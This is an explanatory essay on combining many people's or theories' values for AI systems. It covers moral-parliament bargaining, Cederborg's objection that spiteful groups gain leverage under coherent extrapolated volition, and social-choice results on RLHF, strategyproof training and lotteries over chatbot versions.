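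When the representatives can gain from a contract, the Nash bargaining solution determines which one they choose. Nash showed that it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change the result.
- No other possible deal is a Pareto improvement on it.
- Parties with the same utilities and the same disagreement point get the same utility.
- Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

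Because of the first condition, the theories don't need a common unit, and multiplying all of a theory's values by a million doesn't give it more influence.

In one example, a donor named Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is bad. If the theories' representatives each spend half the money separately, one funds a fertility programme, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and nets, the spending is worth 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the first theory and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the second. The disagreement point is *f* = *c* = 0.5, which is worth 0 on both. The two values add up to 6*m*, so their product is highest when all the money goes to nets, which is worth 3 on each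 theory.

When a decision can't be divided in this way, the representatives hold lottery tickets instead of money, and the disagreement point is the benchmark lottery. Suppose a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a rescuer can fully block only one shaft. On a view like the philosopher Peter Singer's, all the animals count equally, while on a view like Shelly Kagan's, also a philosopher, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Blocking neither shaft saves some animals in each.

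| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Coin flip between the two theories' favourites | 15 | 7.5 |

Neither view ranks blocking neither shaft first, but both prefer it to the coin flip, so the representatives agree on it.

Sometimes the representatives have nothing to trade, as when a person can save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing one man in front of it. If the person has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in a theory that forbids it, the lottery gives a 10% chance of killing the man. The three philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable. They offer an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but the person takes whichever action the lottery makes most likely. This is Bostrom's trick again,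 and it has the same weakness when similar options split the votes.

### An AI for all of humanity

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to people instead of theories. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the aim with two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should bring a kind they both like. If there is none, you can look for a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. The full proposal would act on what people would want if they were wiser, but only where most of them would agree.

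Yudkowsky thought a few people with strong preferences should be able to outweigh many with weak ones, so he didn't want this to be a simple majority vote. Bostrom's parliament seemed to allow that, since delegates can spend most of their influence on one issue. For example, a small group of vegans who strongly objected to hurting animals should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligent AI could give them everything else.

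Bostrom's trick fits awkwardly with this proposal, because the AI has to imagine people who know everything it knows, including that there is no lottery. For the trick to work, their delegates would have to know less than the people they represent.

### Leverage from spite

Cederborg found a worse problem: the more harm a party wants to do, the more the others will concede to get it to settle for something else. Suppose there are 100 parties, and one of them sincerely wants an outcome that would leave each of the others 1,000 units worse off. If the talks fail, this party has a 1-in-100 chance of getting its way, so each of the others faces an expected loss of 10 units and would concede up to that much to avoid the risk. If the outcome would leave them only 100 units worse off, they would each concede at most 1 unit.

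In Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), the harmful party is a tiny group of fanatics who think everybody else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They would accept a lesser punishment if it were much more likely. The heretics' delegates believe that every vote for the worst punishment adds to its chance, so they agree to vote for the lesser one. The lesser punishment can still be appalling, as long as the AI could devise something far worse. One reviewer of the post pointed out that the problem also arises on a small scale, with some cake and five people, one of whom is a sadist who wants to spank the other four. If each of the four minds a spanking as much as losing five slices of cake, each would give up a slice to avoid a one-in-five chance of being spanked.

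In 2023, after reading Cederborg's argument, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting it. If 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can "steal the entire future". Yudkowsky called this a more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

Bargaining might end well short of the entire future, however, which is the most the others would be willing to give. Suppose the 99% agree about everything and value the future in proportion to the share of its resources they control, with 1 for all of it and 0 for none. The spiteful 1% also value resources in proportion to their share, but they like harming everyone else very slightly more than owning everything. The table compares the most the others would concede with the Nash bargaining solution.

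| Cost to each other person if the spiteful group wins the draw | Expected cost of having no deal | Most the others would concede | Spiteful group's share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (it only takes everything) | 0.01 | 1% of the resources | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1 | Everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Everything, and further harm costing 9 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Everything, and further harm costing 99 | 100% |

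In Yudkowsky's example, which is close to the third row, the Nash solution would give the spiteful group about 2% of the future, twice its share of the population. The group's leverage still grows with the harm it wants to do, and an AI that can create vast numbers of suffering minds could make that harm enormous. How bad this gets depends on whether people's utilities have a lower limit and on how the delegates bargain. A group that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer might get everything, even in the third row.

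If the option with the most votes really wins, the worst punishment would never have happened, because only 1% would have voted for it. The other 99% make concessions only because their delegates believe it could happen. The people with leverage are those who would settle for something else, not the most single-minded haters. A group that cared only about other people's losses, in strict proportion to their size, would prefer a 1% chance that everyone loses 1,000 to any certain loss below 10. It would have no deal to offer, so it would vote for the worst outcome and lose.

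Stipulating that delegates don't engage in blackmail, as Bostrom wanted to, would not help here because nobody is making a threat. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for what the fanatics want most.

### Why moral theories are less of a problem

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that the parliament is much safer when its members are theories one person finds plausible, as Bostrom intended, than when they are billions of people. It would be surprising if one of those theories favored harming another, but among billions of people some are certain to want others hurt.

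A theory can have this kind of leverage without being hostile to another theory, though, as long as it favours something the others consider terrible. If Kira gave 1% to a religious view on which sinners deserve eternal torment, her other theories would have good reason to bargain with it. She is protected mainly because tormenting someone for eternity isn't among her options. An AI that used a moral parliament to guide its own actions might have no such limit. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue for a parliamentary approach to aligning AI and suggest ways of testing it. One useful test would be to include a few delegates for a harshly retributive theory and see how much they gained.

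### A floor under utilities

In the 2010 discussion, Dai suggested a way to deal with delegates who threaten to do something terrible unless they get their way. The designers could set a lower limit on each delegate's utility, equal to the value of the draw. The delegates would then treat any worse outcome as equal to the draw, so threats would have no effect on them.

Dai had threats in mind, but the floor also reduces a spiteful group's leverage. In the table row where the spiteful group would make everyone else worse off by 1,000, the draw is worth 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9 to each of the 99%. With the floor, their delegates count the terrible outcome as −9 instead of −999. They then value the draw at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9) = 0.9, and would concede at most 0.1 instead of 10.

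The floor works by making delegates misrepresent the people they speak for. If the lottery is real, delegates may leave those people with a 1% chance of an outcome the people would have given up everything to avoid. If the lottery is fictitious, there is no such risk, and the floor is a much better idea. But delegates would still treat all outcomes below the floor as equally bad, even if one is moderately bad and another is the worst imaginable.

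### Allowing only Pareto improvements

Another fix keeps the random dictator but lets the delegates vote only for Pareto improvements on a world without the AI. This rules out torturing heretics, because it would leave the heretics worse off. The worst a spiteful winner could do is keep all the benefits of the AI for itself. The first row of the table shows this case, in which a 1% group gets 1%.

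Cederborg replies that for billions of people the list would be empty, because everything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, would make things worse for somebody. One reader disagreed and gave an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake, and the AI can make 20 more. The fanatic gains 1 for every cake it receives and loses 1 for every cake a heretic receives. If the AI gives the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and every heretic gains 1, so nobody is worse off, although the division is unfair.

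The example works because the fanatic will accept a trade. Cederborg's counterexample was a man called Bob, who believes that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so. Bob would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, no matter how much cake it offers him. Together, Bob and one heretic who objects to punishment rule out every option. The reader accepted this and suggested comparing each option with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Cederborg replied that someone else might accept an AI that never acted but object to anything done by an AI that did not punish heretics.

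The problem can also arise without malice. In another of Cederborg's examples, the builders of an ancient Egyptian temple took their stones from an older one. One person thinks the AI has a duty to restore the older temple, another thinks it has a duty to restore the newer one, and each would rather have no AI than one that does the wrong thing. Either demand alone would be easy to satisfy.

Whether real people hold such absolute views is an empirical question, and most people who say they do would probably accept some compromise. But the rule fails if even two people out of billions are incompatible. The designers could rescue the rule only by ignoring some objections, and they would then be deciding whose objections count instead of leaving that to the rule.

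### Dropping the lottery, or relying on reflection

The designers could also remove the lottery and let the delegates bargain under an ordinary vote. A tiny group of fanatics would then have almost no leverage, but any majority that agreed on everything could do what it liked to everyone else.

A more hopeful reply is that people would stop wanting to harm others if they reflected on it. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but could be talked out of it. Hatred of heretics could plausibly fade too, since much of it rests on religious beliefs that may be false. The reader who proposed the cake example made this argument about Bob. Cederborg answered that Bob's view is a value, not a belief. A simple feeling that certain people deserve punishment doesn't rest on reasoning that new facts could undermine.

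Both are partly right. Reflection would probably remove many such wishes, but it would have to remove nearly all of them. The expected harm without a deal is the spiteful group's share of the population multiplied by the harm it wants to do. To reduce the expected harm from 10 to 0.01, reflection would have to shrink the group from one person in 100 to one in 100,000. The designers could choose an extrapolation method that was sure to eliminate the rest, but they would be putting their own values into the method.

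### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own repair changes which preferences the AI counts. The AI ignores any preference about a particular person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' delegates can then no longer vote for punishing heretics, so the heretics don't need to make concessions to avoid punishment.

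A stricter version is easier to define mathematically. Let *x* be what happens to a fanatic, *z* what happens to everyone else, and *y* the rest of the world. The AI replaces the fanatic's utility *u*(*x*, *z*, *y*) with the highest value it could have for any *z*, so it scores each outcome as if everyone else's lives were already exactly as the fanatic would like. Since changing other people's lives no longer affects the score, the fanatic's delegate has no reason to bargain over them. But the same formula would also remove a mother's concern for her children, which Cederborg's rule keeps.

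The reader from the earlier exchange suggested a narrower change, in which the AI would ignore only the wish that other people suffer. Cederborg objected that this would miss people like Bob, who may not care about suffering as such but think an AI that fails to punish is unethical and don't want an unethical AI in charge.

Cederborg's rule seems the most promising of these repairs because it removes the source of the leverage without giving everyone a veto over everything. But the AI will sometimes refuse to do what almost everybody wants. Cederborg imagines a man called Dave who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it, but under this rule the AI would leave him alone.

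The rule also needs to define when a preference is about somebody. A wish that Dave had a different personality is clearly about Dave. If his neighbours just don't want to hear the cracking, their wish is about what they hear, but the AI may be able to satisfy it only by changing what Dave does. Pollution, noise and the upbringing of children raise the same difficulty, and the designers would have to settle the definition before the delegates could start to bargain.

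## Putting the rules into trained models

Chatbot companies already combine many people's values, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a company shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. It pools the replies and fits a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a score *r*. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. The fit usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* is 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*))). Because the model has only one set of scores for everyone, disagreement between people is treated as noise.

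If people really disagree, the fit works as a vote. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. So if every pair comes up equally often, the answer that wins the most comparisons gets the highest score, as in the Borda count. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed this out in 2023. Maura-Rivero gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. A majority puts blue first, but red wins 7 comparisons and blue wins 6, so the training favours red. If nobody had asked about green, the training would have favoured blue.

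Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reports that when the score has to be a weighted sum of an answer's measurable features, the fitted scores can also put one answer above another even though everyone prefers the second. The Borda count can't produce this result, and a different rule, based on majority votes between pairs, also avoids it.

### Averaging people's weights

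A designer can work out each person's values separately and then combine them, instead of pooling the replies. The Moral Machine, an online project, asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid a crash. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using the answers to estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature of an outcome. The car would choose the outcome that scores higher under the average of everyone's weights.

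In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) tested this proposal on a simple model with a majority and a minority group, where all members of a group have the same weights. With two features, one can draw each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. The share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180°.

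Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles. The average arrow points 23° away from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. If the arrows are 150° apart, it wins only about 13%. The minority's share of wins is below 30% in both cases and shrinks as the disagreement grows, even though everyone is honest.

The minority does worse when groups lie about what they want. In the right-angle case, the majority can report an arrow tilted 25° away from the minority's, so that the average points exactly where the majority wants. The minority can't improve its result by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever an equilibrium exists in which neither group randomizes its report. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the true arrows is less than 180° − arcsin(*α*/(1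 − *α*)), where *α* is the minority's share. For a 30% minority, the limit is about 155°. If two groups of similar size want nearly opposite things, each keeps wanting to change its report in response to the other's.

Real groups are less uniform and know less about each other's reports, so a real majority would probably win less often than this. Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight gives nobody a reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The random-dictator rule is also strategyproof and gives the minority its way 30% of the time, but they repeat the old objection that it leaves too much to chance for a momentous decision.

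### Measuring a model by its impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to build the random-dictator rule into a trained model without drawing a dictator. They treat an AI's behaviour as a long series of *queries*, each a choice between two options. They describe every option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features.

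For example, suppose half of a chatbot's queries require a choice between a detailed and a brief answer, and the other half require a choice between a cautious and a bold answer. Mia gives detail a weight of 4 and caution a weight of 1. Noah and Olga each give detail a weight of −1 and caution a weight of −4, so they want brief, bold answers and care more about boldness than brevity.

The model's *impact* is a list with one number for each feature. It is the average of *α*(*p* − ½) over all the queries, where *α* is the first option's features minus the second's and *p* is the probability that the model picks the first option. A person with weights *w* prefers the first option to the second by *w*·*α*, the sum of each weight times the matching difference. That person therefore gains *w*·(impact) per query on average, compared with a model that tosses a coin for every query.

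This makes everyone's welfare linear in the impact. If a model's impact is halfway between those of two other models, each person's welfare is halfway between too. Welfare is not linear in the model's parameters, because the probability of choosing an option follows an S-shaped curve as the parameters change. The set of achievable impacts is a solid with flat faces and no dents, so standard methods can find the impact with the highest total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a weighted total of people's welfare.

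In the example, a random dictator would choose detailed answers and cautious answers a third of the time each. Each number in the impact is then ½ × (⅓ − ½) = −1/12. Mia's welfare is 4 × (−1/12) + 1 × (−1/12), or about −0.42, so she would be better off with coin tosses.

| Rule | Detailed answers | Cautious answers | Mia's welfare | Noah's and Olga's, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
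| Majority vote on each query | Never | Never | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Highest total welfare | Always | Never | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

### A random dictator without the draw

A single model can reproduce the first row of the table. If its own weights for detail and caution are both −0.69, it picks the detailed answer with probability 1/(1 + e^0.69), which is one third, and the cautious answer with the same probability. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one fixed set of parameters can almost always give each person the same average welfare as the draw. The exception is a target on the edge of the achievable set. For example, if all three people wanted cautious answers, the model would have to give them 100% of the time, and its parameters could only approach that.

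The model still relies on chance, but the chance is spread across its answers instead of concentrated in one draw. Because linear utilities add up across queries, the results average out over millions of questions, as they do when a group holds many separate draws. A single, permanent choice of objective would still carry the full risk.

The rule is still strategyproof in this form if the designers fix each person's share of influence beforehand. Mia gains nothing by exaggerating, because she favours the same answers whether her weight on detail is 4 or 400. But under the rule that maximizes total welfare, she could claim a weight of 100 on caution and get cautious answers as well as detailed ones.

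Gibbard's 1977 theorem leaves almost no alternative to the random-dictator rule, but it assumes that parties may rank the options in any order. Linear utilities rule out most of those rankings. Noah's preference for brief answers can't depend on how the model handles caution, so the designers can treat each query as a separate vote between two options. Majority vote is strategyproof in that case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any query-by-query rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for an option never lowers its chance of being chosen. For example, the designers could require a two-thirds majority to overturn a default. If they instead make each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, the result is the random-dictator rule again. Nobody has explicitly described every strategyproof rule for parties with linear utilities.

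Making a rule strategyproof can greatly reduce total welfare. In the example, the random-dictator rule achieves only 19% of the highest total welfare, because it ignores how much more each person cares about one feature than the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever chances the designers fix for the draw, some sets of preferences bring this share arbitrarily close to zero. This happens, for example, when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

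The last rule in the table leads to a compromise option that leaves all three people in the example better off than the draw would. The designers can look for such compromises by maximizing total welfare while giving nobody less than the draw would. But that rule uses the weights people report, so it rewards lying. If Noah claimed to care as much about brevity as about boldness, his real welfare would rise from 0.75 to 1.04.

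### Tests on four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare an equal-chance random dictator would lose in practice. Their data came from people choosing which of two patients should get a kidney, 19 people connected with a food charity choosing where to send donations, 2,387 people choosing between chatbot answers, and Moral Machine participants choosing whom a car should hit. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices.

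| Choices | Share of the best total welfare lost | Average lead of the majority over the minority | How often the linear model predicted a person's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss is smallest where people agree most, and none of the four cases comes close to the worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things and differed over how much each mattered. With chatbot answers, the random-dictator rule, ordinary pooled training and even the rule with the highest total each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because meeting a few people's wishes made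 everyone else worse off.

The figures depend on how well the linear model fits. For trolley problems, it predicted choices only slightly better than a coin toss, so part of the apparent disagreement may be error in the estimated weights. The total also needs a common unit, which here depends on how consistently each person chooses. Someone who nearly always chooses the same way gets larger weights than someone who wavers, and therefore counts for more in the total, whether or not they care more.

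Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled training has the same average impact as picking a random labeler for each query and following that labeler's choice, provided the training queries resemble the ones the model later receives. This is compatible with the result that pooled training is a Borda count, because the two results apply to different uses of the scores. The random-labeler result applies to a model that chooses between answers with the probabilities in the fitted formula. A company that instead trains its chatbot hard to maximize the score pushes it towards the single top-scoring answer, which is the Borda winner.

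Even the first kind of model gives labelers a reason to misreport unless their choices are perfectly consistent. Someone who prefers detailed answers and picks them 70% of the time could gain influence by picking them every time. A labeler's influence also depends on how many comparisons they make, so whoever recruits the labelers sets each labeler's weight.

### Training methods that discourage lying

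Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest labeler can badly distort the results of an existing method that estimates each labeler's weights and maximizes total welfare. A labeler who disagrees with everyone else can claim to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. In the worst case, the resulting model is almost arbitrarily far from the best one. They also prove that with *k* labelers, no strategyproof training method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest total welfare without further assumptions about the problem.

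Their own method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, relies on such an assumption. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's choices. The method estimates each labeler's weights with a margin of error, then takes the median weight for each feature. The margins of error leave a range of possible medians, and the method picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

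The extra assumption is that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others, as the chatbot can with detail and caution. Otherwise, a labeler could lie about one feature to influence another. If the assumption holds and the estimates are perfect, the best model sets each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature. In the example, the median weights are −1 for detail and −4 for caution, so Mia again loses on both.

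With imperfect estimates, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Suppose there are *d* features and *k* labelers, each of whom makes *n* comparisons. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), as long as the comparisons cover the whole range of things the model might do. The model's shortfall in average welfare is at most of the order of √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), so this guarantee is useful only if *n* grows faster than *k*². With 1,000 labelers, that could mean millions of comparisons each, although the method may do better than its guarantee.

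The first term shrinks only if the median weights approach the average weights as the group grows, which won't happen if a minority cares much more than the majority. A thousand copies each of Mia, Noah and Olga would still have a median of −1 on detail and an average of about 0.67. The downside of using this method to protect against lying is therefore smallest in groups where intense minorities are rare.

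### Welfare that comparisons can't reveal

Honest labelers don't solve the problem either, because comparisons carry limited information about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume users choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities multiplied by a number *β*. The higher *β* is, the more consistently users pick the answer they like better. At *β* = 5, a user who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

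Suppose *β* = 5 and 20% of users value answer *x* at 1 and all other answers at 0. The other 80% value *x* at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group picks *x* almost every time, while the second group picks the other answer only 62% of the time. *x* therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is only 0.08. If each user makes one comparison, no method can determine from the pooled results that *x* is better.

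Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases no method can guarantee a distortion below (*β*/2)(1 + e^(−*β*))/(1 − e^(−*β*)), which is about 2.5 at *β* = 5. Even the best method may therefore achieve only about 39% of the best average utility. For standard training that is free to choose any answer, they can guarantee only that the distortion is at most the square of this bound, which means achieving at least about 16% of the best average utility.

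In practice, companies keep the trained model close to the original, and this can make standard training far worse. Suppose most users love answer *c*, slightly like *a* and don't like *b*, while a tiny minority likes only *b*, and nearly all the comparisons involve *c*. The majority's slight liking for *a* hardly helps it against *c*, whereas the minority reliably picks *b* over *c*, so *b* can end up with a higher score than *a*. This does no harm if the model can answer *c*. But if the original model almost never gave that answer, the trained model may be limited to *a* and *b*, and training then favors *b*, though most users prefer *a*. In examples like this, the distortion grows exponentially with *β*.

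*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, avoids this failure. It trains the model against an opponent instead of a single score, and rewards the model when people prefer its answer to the opponent's. Training stops when no opponent can win more than half of the comparisons. The same game defines a maximal lottery, and Maura-Rivero proves that this training approximates one. The method would choose blue in the five-person example. Gölz and colleagues show that it always achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. This holds even when the model must stay close to the original, because the opponent must stay equally close.

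This is the strongest argument for replacing the standard method, but it concerns average utility, which can be high even when a minority is treated badly. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found this problem when using maximal lotteries to choose between language models. The lotteries were very sensitive to the mix of users and could favour models that did badly on certain tasks or for certain groups. Their *robust lotteries* instead maximize the worst result over a range of plausible changes in that mix. On large sets of human comparisons, these gave more reliable win rates across users. However, the method is for evaluating finished models, and anyone using it to train a model on a group's preferences would first have to decide which changes in the mix are plausible.

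### Mixtures that every party accepts

A developer can also mix finished models instead of training a new one. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a cautious chatbot that gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests. A permissive version has rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team will accept at most 0.5% harmful replies and a customer at most 10% refusals, so neither version satisfies both. But if the developer sends 55% of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one, the rates are 0.46% and 9.6%, which both the team and the customer accept.

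The developer may not know these limits. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) show how to find an acceptable mixture with only yes-or-no questions. Their algorithm proposes a lottery over the available versions and asks each party whether it accepts. When a party refuses, the algorithm works out exactly which lotteries that party would accept. It searches between a version the party accepts and one it rejects, halving the gap with each question until it finds the point where the answer changes. It then proposes a lottery that fits all the answers so far, and repeats these steps until everyone accepts or no lottery remains.

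This always gives the right answer if each party accepts any lottery whose average utility for that party reaches a fixed minimum, and if the utilities and minimums are multiples of a known small unit. For a fixed number of versions and a fixed unit, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to *n*², where *n* is the number of parties. Choosing at random which parties to study in detail reduces the number of questions in large groups, but a method that is always correct cannot skip questioning most of the parties.

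In the running example, suppose each party insists on at least 0.4, slightly more than the benchmark lottery gives it. The algorithm would find an acceptable lottery at *d* = 0.8, such as choosing D for certain, and would prove that none exists at *d* = 0.2. Like the two-ballot method, it doesn't require the parties to report utilities. But Choo and colleagues assume that the parties answer truthfully, and a party that would accept 0.4 may refuse anything below 0.8 in the hope of a better offer.

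Sometimes no mixture satisfies everyone. If a regulator also limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58%. The developer could choose the mixture that the fewest parties reject, but would then treat missing the customer's limit by two percentage points the same as missing it by five.

Teh and Goldberg therefore minimize the size of the violations. They can't tell from yes-or-no answers how much a party minds a violation, so they measure how far the mixture is from one the party would accept. In the chatbot example, this is the share of conversations that the developer would have to reroute. The largest violation is smallest when two thirds of conversations go to the cautious version. That mixture produces 0.37% harmful replies and 11% refusals. Minimizing the average violation doesn't determine a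 single share, because every share from 58% to 75% gives the same average.

Measuring distance this way gives the parties a common unit, but only by treating a rerouted conversation as equally important to the regulator and the customer. The regulator might reasonably object that a harmful reply is worse than a refusal. The developer could give the regulator's violations more weight, but can't tell how much more from the parties' yes-or-no answers.
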